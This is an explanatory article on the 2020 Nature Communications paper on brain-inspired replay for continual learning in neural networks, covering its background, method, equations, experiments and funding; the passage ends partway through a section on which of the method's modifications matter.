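# Brain-inspired replay for continual learning: the 2020 paper by van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias

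## The forgetting problem and the origins of the paper

Brain-inspired replay is a method for training an artificial neural network on a series of classification problems without the network losing what it learned from the earlier ones. Van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias introduced it in *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks*, published in Nature Communications in August 2020. While the network trains on new material, it also generates and rehearses approximations of its own internal activity for older material. The idea comes from neuroscience, where many researchers think the brain protects memories by reactivating the patterns of activity that represent them.

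Brain-inspired replay is a method for continual learning, which means training one network on data that arrive in sequence, when the earlier data are no longer available.

### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network contains a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training gradually changes them until the network's outputs match the right answers for the training examples. Suppose a network learns to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and then trains only on twos and threes. Because the second round of training includes no examples of zeros or ones, the parameters drift to values that suit twos and threes, and performance on zeros and ones collapses. According to *Continual Learning with Deep Generative Replay* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2017), Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen named this effect catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting, in the 1980s.

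The network has enough room for all the tasks, since it can learn them all if each batch mixes examples from every task. Van de Ven and Tolias (2019) showed this in *Three scenarios for continual learning* with MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. They split the ten digits into five pairs and trained a modest network (two hidden layers of 400 units) on one pair after another. At the end it identified 19.9% of the test digits, about what a network would score if it knew only the last pair. A network of the same size trained on all the pairs together scored 97.9%.

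Outside the laboratory, similar examples usually come close together in time rather than interleaved with different ones. An engineer can always collect all the data again and retrain on the full set, but the work this takes grows with everything the system has learned.

### Three versions of the problem

The difficulty of continual learning depends heavily on what the network has to answer at test time, which researchers had often left unstated. Van de Ven and colleagues give the example of an agent that first learns to classify cats and dogs, and later cows and horses. One would expect this agent to be able to tell a cat from a cow, but many of the standard tests did not require it.

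In task-incremental learning (Task-IL), the network receives the identity of the task along with each test image, so it chooses only between cat and dog, or between cow and horse, and never has to tell a cat from a cow. In class-incremental learning (Class-IL), the network must choose among all the classes it has seen so far, so it has to separate cats from cows even though no batch of training data contained both. Domain-incremental learning (Domain-IL) lies between these two in difficulty. The possible answers stay the same while the kind of input changes, and the network does not receive a label for the kind of input. One example from van de Ven and Tolias is an agent that must survive in several environments but never has to identify which one it is in.

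The same data can be used for all three scenarios. With the five pairs of digits, the network must decide in Task-IL whether a digit is, for example, a 0 or a 1, and in Class-IL which of the ten digits it is. In Domain-IL, it only has to decide whether the digit is the first or second member of its pair, that is, whether it is even or odd.

Part of the gap in difficulty between Task-IL and Class-IL comes from how the output units are used. A classifier has one output unit per class and turns the units' activity into probabilities. In Task-IL, the experimenter can restrict the choice to the units of the relevant task, so the network doesn't have to work out which task an input belongs to. In Class-IL, the network has to choose among the units for every class seen so far.

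The scheme assumes that training comes in clearly separated blocks, and van de Ven and Tolias acknowledged that it does not apply when one task gradually changes into the next. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), a review, notes that later work extended the three scenarios to that case.

### The rival methods

By 2020 there were several well-known ways to reduce forgetting. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) and synaptic intelligence (SI), both from 2017, protect the parameters themselves. After each task, EWC estimates how much every parameter mattered for that task, and from then on it penalises changes in proportion. When the network trains on task $K$, it minimises

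$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{current}} + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{1}{2} \sum_i F_{ii}^{(k)} \left(\theta_i - \hat{\theta}_i^{(k)}\right)^2$$

where $\theta_i$ is the present value of parameter $i$, $\hat{\theta}_i^{(k)}$ is its value at the end of task $k$, and $\lambda$ sets how strict the protection is. The importance $F_{ii}^{(k)}$ (a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix) measures how sensitive the network's predictions on task $k$ are to that parameter. SI uses a similar penalty but builds its importance estimates during training, by adding up how much each parameter's movement contributed to reducing the error.

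Context-dependent gating (XdG) keeps tasks apart by switching off a different random subset of hidden units for each one. It works only in Task-IL, because choosing the right subset at test time requires the task's identity. This requirement had made some comparisons hard to interpret. In *Generative replay with feedback connections as a general strategy for continual learning*, van de Ven and Tolias (2018) pointed out that the original XdG study reported a large improvement over methods that were not given the task's identity.

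Learning without forgetting (LwF) records how the old network responds to the new task's inputs, then trains the updated network to keep responding in the same way. For each input, it records the predicted probability of every class (the "soft targets") instead of a single best guess, a technique known as distillation. The method seems strange at first, because the network rehearses an old task, such as recognizing zeros and ones, on images from a new one, such as twos and threes.

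The most direct remedy is to keep some of the old examples and mix them into the new training data. This method, called replay of stored data, works, but van de Ven and colleagues wanted to avoid it for two reasons. First, privacy or safety rules may forbid keeping the data, and the store becomes unwieldy as the tasks multiply. The second reason matters only if the method is also meant to model the brain. It is doubtful that a brain could store every pixel of an image, and human memory is plainly imperfect.

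### Replay in the brain

The hippocampus is a structure deep in the brain that is central to forming new memories. When an animal has an experience, its neurons fire in a particular pattern, and parts of that pattern recur later, during sleep or quiet waking. Neuroscientists call this replay. It occurs mostly during brief bursts of hippocampal activity known as sharp-wave ripples, and it spreads from the hippocampus to the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Most neuroscientists think it helps to stabilise new memories. The best-known evidence comes from rodents, though *Mesoscopic description of hippocampal replay and metastability in spiking neural networks* also cites imaging studies that look for similar reactivation in people. Van de Ven was the lead author of a 2016 paper in *Neuron* on hippocampal reactivation and memory.

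An influential theory of complementary learning systems holds that the hippocampus records recent experience quickly and the cortex absorbs it slowly over many replays. Shin and colleagues argued that the hippocampus looks more like a generator than a recording device, which would make replay of stored data a less obvious machine counterpart. They cited an experiment in which researchers stimulated certain memory traces in the hippocampus and created a memory of something that had never happened. *A neural network account of memory replay and knowledge consolidation* reaches a similar position from the study of categories. People learn categories from many thousands of experiences, so storing each one for replay would be impractical, and replaying made-up typical examples could work better.

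### From pseudorehearsal to generative replay

Rehearsal without stored data predates deep learning. In 1995 Anthony Robins proposed pseudorehearsal, which feeds a trained network completely random inputs, records its outputs, and mixes those input-output pairs into the training data for the next task. The pairs preserve some record of the network's earlier behaviour. Van de Ven and Tolias describe the approach as fairly successful with very simple, artificial inputs but unsuccessful with more complicated ones. It fails there because random pixels look nothing like a photograph or even a digit, and a network's behaviour on noise does little to determine its behaviour on real images.

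*Online Contrastive Divergence with Generative Replay* (Mocanu, Torres Vega and colleagues, 2016) used a restricted Boltzmann machine, an early kind of generative network, to learn what old inputs looked like and produce samples to replay in place of recorded experiences. The paper compared this method with ordinary stored replay on nine datasets.

Shin and colleagues brought the idea to deep networks the following year. Their system, which they called a scholar, is a pair: a generator that produces images and a solver that classifies them. When a new task arrives, the old generator produces imitation images of the earlier tasks and the old solver labels them. A new generator then trains on the mixture of real and imitation images, so that it can later reproduce both, and a new solver trains on the same mixture with its labels. For the solver on task $i$ the loss is

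$$L(\theta_i) = r\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_i}\big[L(S(x;\theta_i),y)\big] + (1-r)\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim G_{i-1}}\big[L(S(x';\theta_i),\,S(x';\theta_{i-1}))\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the new data $D_i$. The second penalizes differences between the new solver's outputs and the old solver's on images $x'$ from the old generator $G_{i-1}$, and $r$ sets the balance between the two terms. If the generator were perfect, this would be equivalent to training on all the real data at once.

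In one control, which was close to Robins's method, they replaced the generated images with random noise, paired with the old solver's responses, and the network forgot about as badly as before. With generated digits, a solver that saw two classes at a time came close to the accuracy of one that replayed the real images. They also reported a limitation. The method depends entirely on the generator, and performance slipped when they tried the same class-by-class training on photographs of house numbers.

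Jonathan Schwarz and colleagues objected in 2018 that generative replay only moves the forgetting from the classifier to the generator, which must itself learn one task after another. Van de Ven and Tolias partly answered this objection in their 2018 preprint. In a test with ten successive tasks, the generator's images of the first task were visibly poor by the end, but the classifier still remembered that task, which suggests that replay does not have to be very good. They also found that a separate generator roughly doubled training time compared with SI, so they merged it into the classifier by adding feedback connections from the hidden layers back to the input. In most experiments this almost halved the training time, with little or no loss of accuracy. The 2020 method keeps this design.

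The 2018 preprint was also where the three scenarios first appeared, and the 2019 one gave them a fuller treatment with a wider comparison. Its results for the five pairs of digits, as average percentages over 20 runs, were these:

| Method | Task-IL | Domain-IL | Class-IL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sequential training | 87.2 | 59.2 | 19.9 |
| XdG | 99.1 | – | – |
| EWC | 98.6 | 64.0 | 20.0 |
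| SI | 99.1 | 65.4 | 20.0 |
| LwF | 99.6 | 71.5 | 23.9 |
| Generative replay | 99.5 | 95.7 | 90.8 |
| Generative replay with distillation | 99.6 | 96.8 | 91.8 |
| iCaRL (keeps 2,000 stored images) | – | – | 94.6 |
| Joint training on all data so far | 99.7 | 98.4 | 97.9 |

Every method more or less solves the problem in the first column, but in the last column EWC and SI are indistinguishable from doing nothing. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain this. In 2018 EWC had barely helped even in Task-IL, and van de Ven and Tolias later found that it needed a penalty several orders of magnitude stronger than people normally tried. The stronger penalty raised its Task-IL score from about 85% to nearly 99%, but its Class-IL score stayed at 20%.

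By 2019 the case for generative replay was strong, but only for handwritten digits. Both preprints acknowledged that digits are easy to generate and left open whether the approach would work on more complicated images. Other groups were already reporting that it scaled badly, and the 2020 paper was meant to solve that problem.

### Funding and authorship

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, partly funded the work through its Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M) program. *Toward Machines that Improve with Experience*, DARPA's announcement of 16 March 2017, described a four-year program to develop systems that learn from new situations while they operate, within limits that they cannot override. In the announcement, program manager Hava Siegelmann said that extending an existing system to a new kind of situation meant taking it out of service and retraining it, an approach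 she called "just not scalable". One of the program's two technical areas covered new machine-learning systems and ways to monitor and limit them. The other covered the principles by which living things learn and whether machines could use them.

Van de Ven and colleagues acknowledge L2M support under contract HR0011-18-2-0025 in the 2020 paper and in the preprints of 2018 and 2019. In all three, they also acknowledge funding from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the US intelligence community's counterpart to DARPA, under contract D16PC00003, and a research fellowship from IBRO-ISN, a joint scheme of two international neuroscience societies.

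According to the paper's contribution statement, all three authors conceived the work and reviewed and edited the text. Van de Ven, then at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston and the University of Cambridge, developed the method, wrote the software, ran and analysed the experiments, made the figures and wrote the first draft. Tolias, of Baylor and Rice University, supervised the project and provided resources, and he and van de Ven obtained the funding. The authors declared no competing interests.

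The paper lists Siegelmann's affiliation as the University of Massachusetts Amherst. According to DARPA's staff page, *Dr. Hava Siegelmann*, she joined the agency in July 2016 on leave from that university. DARPA's *Researchers Selected to Develop Novel Approaches to Lifelong Machine Learning* (2018) names her as the manager leading L2M in May 2018, and DARPA (2019) lists her as a program manager in its Information Innovation Office in March 2019. UMass Amherst's profile, *Hava Siegelmann*, describes a completed four-year term, while an interviewer for Federal News Network mentioned three years at the agency when speaking with her. Neither source gives an end date.

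## How the method works

Van de Ven and colleagues started with a plain version of generative replay, similar to the design of Shin and colleagues, and made five changes to it.

### Standard generative replay

In the plain version, the generator is a variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress each input into a short code and rebuild the input from that code. After training, its second half can turn a random code into a new, made-up input. Before each new task, the researchers copy both the classifier and the VAE. As in Shin and colleagues' system, the copies produce labelled imitations of earlier inputs, and the working networks train on these alongside the new data. Each label is the class to which the copied classifier gives the highest probability.

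From task 3 onwards, the VAE learns about task 1 only from imitations produced by an earlier version of itself, so errors can build up from task to task. Copies of the networks keep the replayed material fixed while the working networks change. Generating all the imitations before the new task starts would make these copies unnecessary.

Both networks train on a weighted sum of two losses, one for the real data and one for the imitations:

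$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{N}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{current}} + \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks so far, including the current one. On the fourth task, the real data get a weight of 1/4 and the imitations 3/4, or about 1/4 for each of the three old tasks. Van de Ven and Tolias had used the same rule in 2018 because it leaves no weight to tune. Tuning normally requires running the whole series of tasks several times with different settings, which is impossible for a system that is trained on each task only once.

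The number of imitations per training step also stays fixed, so the computation per step doesn't grow with the number of tasks. If a step uses 256 imitations, all of them represent task 1 during training on task 2, but by task 10 they are split among nine earlier tasks, or about 28 each.

For the classifier, both losses are the usual cross-entropy. The network computes a raw score, or logit, $a_c$ for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

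$$p(c\mid x) = \frac{e^{a_c}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}^{C} = -\log p(y\mid x)$$

where $y$ is the correct class. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. If the first class is correct the loss is 0.14, and if the second is correct it is 2.14. The sum in the softmax covers only the output units that are active in the given scenario, and the same limit applies when the old classifier labels imitations. In Class-IL, the old classifier can label an imitation with any class it had learned by the end of the previous task. In Task-IL, it chooses only among the classes of the task that the imitation is meant to represent.

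### Inside the generator

*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which consists of an encoder and a decoder. Given an input, the encoder produces a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each of the code's latent variables (100 of them in the 2020 paper). The VAE then draws the code at random from the bell curves these define, so the same input can produce different codes. The decoder turns the code back into an input.

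Random draws are awkward for training, which has to work out how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss. Kingma and Welling solved this by writing the draw as

$$z_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j\,\epsilon_j$$

where $\epsilon_j$ is random noise from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). All the randomness now sits in $\epsilon_j$, so the effect of changing $\mu_j$ or $\sigma_j$ is easy to calculate. With a mean of 1.5, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a noise value of −0.4, the latent variable comes out at 1.3. One draw per input was enough in their experiments as long as each batch was fairly large, around 100 inputs, and van de Ven and colleagues also used a single draw.

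Ideally, training would make the real data as probable as possible under the generator. Computing that probability would require summing over every possible code, which is not feasible, so Kingma and Welling derived a lower bound on its logarithm and maximised the bound instead. The corresponding loss has two parts: $\mathcal{L}^{G} = \mathcal{L}^{\text{recon}} + \mathcal{L}^{\text{latent}}$.

The reconstruction term measures how badly the decoder rebuilds the input. For pixel values $x_p$ between 0 and 1 and rebuilt values $\hat{x}_p$, it is

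$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{recon}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[\sum_{p} x_p \log \hat{x}_p + (1-x_p)\log(1-\hat{x}_p)\right]$$

A white pixel (value 1) that the decoder rebuilds as 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss, and one that it rebuilds as 0.1 adds about 2.3.

The latent term keeps the codes in a region from which it is easy to sample. Without it, the encoder could scatter its codes anywhere, and a random code would probably land in a gap where the decoder had never had to produce anything sensible. The term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the encoder's bell curves and a standard normal distribution, called the prior:

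$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{latent}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{100}\left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\right)$$

For one latent variable with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5, the penalty is about 1.44. Most of that (1.125) comes from the mean's distance from 0, and the rest from the distribution being narrower than the prior.

Both of these terms have the wrong sign in the 2020 article. Kingma and Welling's expression for the latent term is part of a bound that is maximised, and van de Ven and colleagues copied it without reversing the sign into a loss that is minimised. Minimising the loss as printed would push codes away from the prior. The sign is correct in the article's general definition of the loss, but wrong again in its two formulas for the latent term in conditional replay.

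### The networks and their sizes

The paper uses three series of tasks. Split MNIST is the five pairs of handwritten digits. In permuted MNIST, every task contains all ten digits, but each task shuffles the pixels in its own fixed way. Split CIFAR-100 divides a collection of small colour photographs into ten tasks of ten classes, with 500 training images per class. All the methods in a comparison share the same basic classifier:

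| | Split MNIST | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 5 | 100 | 10 |
| Convolutional layers | none | none | 5 |
| Fully connected hidden layers | 2 of 400 units | 2 of 2,000 units | 2 of 2,000 units |
| Training steps per task | 2,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Real samples per step | 128 | 256 | 256 |
| Learning rate | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Convolutional layers pass small filters across an image to pick out local patterns. Each unit in a fully connected layer receives input from every unit in the layer below. The VAE's encoder has the same layers as the classifier, and its decoder has roughly the same layers in reverse order.

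### Replay-through-feedback

Replay-through-feedback, the design from the 2018 preprint, merges the classifier with the VAE's encoder because the two have nearly the same layers. The merged network is a VAE with a softmax classification layer attached to the last hidden layer of its encoder. Signals passing forward through the encoder produce a classification, and signals passing back through the decoder produce material to replay.

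The neuroscience argument for merging the generator and the classifier is that the merged network better matches the brain's anatomy. The hippocampus sits at the top of the brain's processing hierarchy and receives information that the cortex has already processed. In the merged network, the lowest layers correspond to early visual cortex and the top layers to the hippocampus, so replay starts at the top and travels down. Two separate networks would most naturally represent the hippocampus (the generator) as sitting beside the cortex (the classifier).

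The merged network has to classify and generate at once, so its loss adds the two objectives together:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{current}} = \mathcal{L}^{C} + \mathcal{L}^{G}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}} = \mathcal{L}^{D} + \mathcal{L}^{G}$$

$\mathcal{L}^{D}$ is the distillation loss, which replaces the ordinary classification loss for replayed samples. Van de Ven and Tolias thought a tunable weight between the two objectives would probably improve performance, but they left it out for the same reason as before. They also suggested that having to reconstruct its inputs might make the network a more robust classifier.

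### Conditional replay

An ordinary VAE can't produce an example of a chosen class. A random code might decode to a cat, a lorry or something in between, whereas people have some control over what they recall. Van de Ven and colleagues therefore replaced the single bell-shaped prior with a mixture that has one bell curve, or mode, per class:

$$p(\mathbf{z}) = \sum_{c=1}^{N_{\text{classes}}} \frac{1}{N_{\text{classes}}}\;\mathcal{N}\!\left(\mathbf{z}\mid\boldsymbol{\mu}^{c}, (\boldsymbol{\sigma}^{c})^2 I\right)$$

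The network generates a cat by drawing a code from the cat mode. Training adjusts the position and width of every mode along with the other parameters. With 100 latent variables and 100 classes, the modes add 20,000 parameters, which is few compared with the four million connections between two layers of 2,000 units.

Giving each class its own mode in the prior should also help when the classifier and generator share a network. A prior with a single mode pulls the codes of all classes towards the same central point, which makes it harder for the classifier to separate them.

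The latent penalty now measures the distance to the mode of the input's own class $y$:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{latent}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{100}\left(\frac{(\mu_j-\mu_j^{y})^2+\sigma_j^2}{(\sigma_j^{y})^2} - 1 - \log\frac{\sigma_j^2}{(\sigma_j^{y})^2}\right)$$

When the latent variables are independent, the general formula for two Gaussians reduces to this one. *KL Divergence Between Gaussians* (Muñoz and Ramele, 2026) derives the general formula step by step. In the earlier example, a latent variable with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 0.5 had a penalty of 1.44 under the standard normal prior. If its class has a mode with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, the penalty falls to 0.5, because the standard deviations now match and only the half-unit gap between the means contributes.

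Replayed samples are harder to deal with because they carry a probability $\tilde{y}_c$ for each class instead of one definite label. Their target is a blend of modes in those proportions, and the divergence from a blend has no exact formula. The penalty becomes

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{latent}} = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{100}\left(1+\log 2\pi+\log\sigma_j^2\right) - \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[\log\sum_{c}\tilde{y}_c\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(\boldsymbol{\mu}+\boldsymbol{\sigma}\odot\boldsymbol{\epsilon}\mid\boldsymbol{\mu}^{c},(\boldsymbol{\sigma}^{c})^2 I\right)\right]$$

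where $\odot$ means multiplying element by element. The first part favours broad codes, and the second favours codes that lie close to the modes of the likely classes. The network estimates the second part from a single random draw, the same one that it passes to the decoder.

*Brain-like replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* (van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias, 2020), an earlier workshop version of the work, derives both formulas. The sign error starts in its appendix, where the Kullback–Leibler divergence has a stray minus in front of the integral, and carries through to the final lines.

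### Gating based on internal context

Context-dependent gating (XdG) requires the task's identity at test time, but van de Ven and colleagues noticed that this is a problem only for the part of the network that classifies. Each replay sample is generated for a class that has already been selected, so the matching subset of units can be selected without outside information. The class label is also available during training on real data. They therefore gated the decoder, which generates the samples, but not the encoder, which is used for classification.

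For each class $c$ there is a fixed random mask $\mathbf{m}^{c}$ of zeros and ones for every hidden layer of the decoder. If $\mathbf{u}$ is the layer's usual activity, the gated activity is

$$\mathbf{h} = \mathbf{m}^{c}\odot\mathbf{u}$$

so every unit with a zero in the mask is silent. On permuted MNIST, where all tasks share the same ten digits, there is one mask per task instead.

The researchers chose the share of silent units by trying a range of values. In a follow-up study, *Class-Incremental Learning with Generative Classifiers* (2021), van de Ven, Li and Tolias settled on 70% for CIFAR-100, or 60% when they combined the method with SI. At 70%, each class uses 600 of the 2,000 units in a layer, and two classes share about 180 units. Learning to generate a new class therefore leaves many of the connections used to generate an old one unchanged.

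The biological precedent is that brains process the same stimulus differently depending on the situation. Experiments have also shown that cues such as smells and sounds can influence which memories an animal or person replays.

### Internal replay

Standard generative replay has to produce complete images. For CIFAR-100, that means generating 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values that must together form a plausible photograph. In internal replay, the decoder stops earlier and generates the activity that an image would cause at the output of the convolutional layers. This activity enters the encoder at that point, as if the convolutional layers had produced it.

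The five convolutional layers reduce an image to a 2 × 2 grid with 256 features at each position, or 1,024 values in total. (The article gives the last layer 254 channels, but its total of 1,024 requires 256.) This representation is a third of the size of the image. Van de Ven and colleagues also hoped it would be easier to imitate, because the early layers of a network untangle much of the complexity of raw pixels. They compare replaying this representation instead of pixels with mental imagery, which does not travel back to the retina.

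To build it, they removed the decoder's last five layers, the ones that would have turned features back into pixels, and moved the reconstruction loss to the hidden level:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{i-recon}} = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{1024}\left(h_i-\hat{h}_i\right)^2\right]$$

Here $h_i$ is the activity of feature $i$ for the real image and $\hat{h}_i$ is the decoder's reconstruction of it. If three features have values of 0.8, 0 and 1.5 and the decoder returns 0.6, 0.1 and 1.5, the squared differences add up to 0.04 + 0.01 + 0 = 0.05.

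Internal replay works only if the layers below the replay point stay nearly constant. If the convolutional layers kept learning, a pattern of features that meant "cat" after task 1 might mean nothing by task 5, and replaying it would train the network on a code it no longer used. Van de Ven and colleagues therefore pre-trained these layers on CIFAR-10, a similar dataset whose ten classes do not overlap with those of CIFAR-100, and froze them after 100 passes through the data. They describe this as simulating development, since early visual areas are not thought to change drastically in adulthood. Every other method in the CIFAR-100 comparison used the same pre-trained layers. The MNIST networks have no convolutional layers, so they did not use internal replay.

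### Distillation

The last change, the use of soft targets, comes from machine learning. In the plain version, the old classifier gives each replayed sample a single label, which can do harm when the sample is poor. If a generated image is halfway between a cat and a dog, labelling it "cat" teaches the network something false. Soft targets, as in LwF, label it as partly cat and partly dog.

Before computing the probabilities, the old network divides its logits by a number $T$, called the temperature, which van de Ven and colleagues set to 2. With logits of 4, 2 and 0 for cat, dog and horse, the effect is as follows:

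| Temperature | Cat | Dog | Horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The order stays the same, but the less likely classes now carry enough weight to affect training. The new network has to match these soft targets at the same temperature:

$$\mathcal{L}^{D} = -\,T^2\sum_{c}\tilde{y}_c\,\log p^{T}(c\mid x)$$

Raising the temperature weakens the training signal by roughly a factor of $T^2$, so the method multiplies the signal by $T^2$, which is 4 here, to make it comparable in size to the signal from ordinary labels. The temperature returns to 1 at test time. With conditional replay, the old classifier still labels each generated example, even when the network is generating a chosen class, such as a cat.

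The workshop version lists only four modifications because its baseline, standard generative replay, already includes distillation. The journal article's baseline uses single labels instead, so distillation counts as a fifth modification.

### One training step on CIFAR-100

Suppose the network has learned three tasks (30 classes in total) and is now training on the fourth in the Class-IL scenario. A copy of the network from the end of task 3 is available.

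The step begins with 256 real images from the ten new classes. The frozen convolutional layers turn each image into 1,024 features. The copy produces 256 replay samples. For each sample, it picks one of the 30 old classes at random, draws a 100-number code from that class's mode, and passes the code through its decoder with that class's mask in place. The decoder outputs 1,024 features for each sample. On average, each old class gets between eight and nine samples.

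The copy then labels the features it generated by passing them through its two fully connected layers and computing probabilities for the 30 old classes at temperature 2. The ten new classes get a probability of zero.

Now the working network processes all 512 sets of features. For each set, its encoder gives a classification over 40 classes and a distribution over codes, and its decoder tries to rebuild the features from a random draw. The total loss, averaged over the samples in each group, is

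$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\mathcal{L}^{C}+\mathcal{L}^{\text{i-recon}}+\mathcal{L}^{\text{latent}}\right)_{\text{real}} + \tfrac{3}{4}\left(\mathcal{L}^{D}+\mathcal{L}^{\text{i-recon}}+\mathcal{L}^{\text{latent}}\right)_{\text{replayed}}$$

The Adam optimiser then slightly adjusts the fully connected layers, the output layer, the decoder and the class modes to reduce this loss. The convolutional layers, the masks and the copy don't change.

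The network repeats this step 5,000 times. By then it has processed 1.28 million real samples and as many generated ones, and has seen each of the task's 5,000 images about 256 times. A copy of the newly trained network then replaces the old copy, and task 5 begins with weights of 1/5 and 4/5. To classify a test image, the network uses only the convolutional layers, the two fully connected layers and the softmax, not the decoder, the class modes or the masks.

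## What the experiments found

Van de Ven and colleagues scored every method by its average accuracy on test images from all the tasks or classes seen so far. The two baselines were ordinary sequential training and joint training.

### How little replay is enough

The first experiments used the five pairs of handwritten digits and the plain version of generative replay. Van de Ven and colleagues ran each method through the series 20 times. As in the 2019 preprint, every method prevented forgetting in Task-IL, but only generative replay learned all ten digits in Class-IL. They concluded that a network might need some form of replay to tell apart classes it never sees together.

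They then tested how much replay the network needs. A training step normally combined 128 real images with 128 generated ones, and they varied the number of generated images from 1 to 256. With one generated image per step, replay remained competitive in Task-IL and still beat every method without replay in Class-IL. In that setting, a network learning the last pair of digits trains on 256,000 real images but only 2,000 generated ones, or about 250 for each of the eight old digits. The weighting of the losses on real and generated images probably helps. The replay loss is an average over the generated images, so on the fifth task a single image gets four-fifths of the weight in the total loss, the same as a full batch.

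The quality of the replayed images also mattered less than one might expect. When the researchers shrank the VAE's hidden layers from 400 units to 10, it produced visibly poor digits, but the classifier's accuracy fell only moderately. LwF's slight advantage over EWC and SI was an earlier hint of this, because LwF rehearses old tasks on the new task's images.

Van de Ven and colleagues suspected that so little replay was enough because keeping knowledge is much easier than acquiring it. To test this, they generated the samples to replay before each new task, then reset the network to new random parameters, so that it had to relearn the old digits from those samples alone. Few or poor samples were no longer enough for the same strong performance, which suggests that such samples can help a network retain digits it already recognises but can't teach it those digits from scratch.

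### One hundred tasks

Permuted MNIST uses a new pixel order for every task and tests whether a method still works over a long series of tasks. Van de Ven and colleagues ran each method through 100 tasks five times in the Domain-IL scenario, so the network did not receive information about which pixel order was in use at test time.

Nicolas Masse and colleagues, who introduced XdG, had already published results for a series of this length. The 2020 paper quotes these figures from their study:

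| Method | Accuracy after 100 tasks | Needs the task's identity at test time |
|---|---|---|
| XdG | about 61% | yes |
| Online EWC | about 70% | no |
| SI | about 82% | no |
| XdG with SI | about 95% | yes |

Online EWC is a more efficient version of EWC that keeps one running total of the importance estimates instead of a separate penalty for every task. The 95% is much higher than the score for SI alone, but it comes from an easier version of the problem, because XdG must be given the pixel order of every test image. Van de Ven and colleagues wanted to know whether replay could match SI without this information.

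Plain generative replay was ahead of SI for the first ten tasks, but its accuracy dropped rapidly after about 15. By that point the generator had relearned the first task from its own generated images more than a dozen times. LwF also did badly, because the scrambled images of one task have nothing in common with those of another and so are useless for rehearsing it.

Brain-inspired replay (BI-R) was still more accurate than SI after all 100 tasks. Combining BI-R with SI raised the accuracy further, to 0.904 ± 0.005 (standard error of the mean). This is about five percentage points below XdG with SI, but the network did not need to be given the task's identity. Since the MNIST networks did not use internal replay, the improvement over plain replay came entirely from the other four modifications.

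### Natural images

Van de Ven and colleagues ran every method ten times on split CIFAR-100. In Task-IL, where the network always chooses among ten classes, EWC, SI and LwF prevented almost all forgetting. Plain generative replay did worse than no protection. The generated images were too poor to be useful, and the weighting rule may have lowered accuracy further, since replayed images account for nine-tenths of the loss by the tenth task. In a 2022 comparison, *Three types of incremental learning*, however, plain replay did better than an unprotected network, scoring 71.4% against 61.4%.

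BI-R removed nearly all the forgetting in Task-IL and outperformed the other methods. Van de Ven and colleagues noted in the workshop version that adding SI did not improve Task-IL results further.

Class-IL was much harder, because by the end the network had to choose among 100 classes. The 2020 article presents most of these results as curves without printed values. In their 2021 follow-up, van de Ven and colleagues used the same benchmark and the same pre-trained layers and gave the final accuracies, again averaged over ten runs:

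| Method | Class-IL accuracy on CIFAR-100 (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sequential training | 7.96 |
| SI | 8.43 |
| EWC | 8.47 |
| Standard generative replay | 9.22 |
| BI-R | 21.51 |
| BI-R with SI | 34.38 |
| Joint training | 54.08 |

The score for BI-R with SI agrees with the 0.344 ± 0.002 in the 2020 article. A network that classified the last ten classes perfectly and got all the others wrong would score 10%, so the first four methods in the table had forgotten almost everything. BI-R alone recovered a little under a third of the accuracy lost to forgetting (the gap between ordinary sequential training and joint training), and BI-R with SI recovered a little over half. In 2020, van de Ven and colleagues knew of no method that did better on this problem without storing data, but they acknowledged that joint training was still far more accurate.

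In this scenario, SI alone improved on ordinary training by only half a point, but adding it to BI-R brought a gain of almost 13 points and produced the best result in the paper.

Two details of the set-up affect how far the comparison can be trusted. First, the 2020 experiments probably understated LwF's performance. With a lower weight on its rehearsal term, LwF scored 25.6% in the 2022 comparison, nearly level with BI-R's 25.8%. Second, the researchers chose settings such as the strength of SI and the share of silent units by running each candidate once through the whole series and comparing final accuracies on the test images. They then made ten new runs with different random seeds. Choosing settings on the test images can slightly inflate a method's score, but EWC and SI had the same advantage, and the gap between them and BI-R is far too large for tuning to explain.

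### Which modifications matter

The first manuscript that van de Ven and colleagues submitted to *Nature Communications* reported only the combined effect of the modifications. One referee refused to recommend acceptance for this reason. The referee argued that because all the modifications came from earlier work, the paper had to show that their combination was what produced such strong results. The referee also objected that nobody could tell whether all of them were necessary. Another referee asked for a detailed breakdown to avoid the impression of a "bag of hacks".

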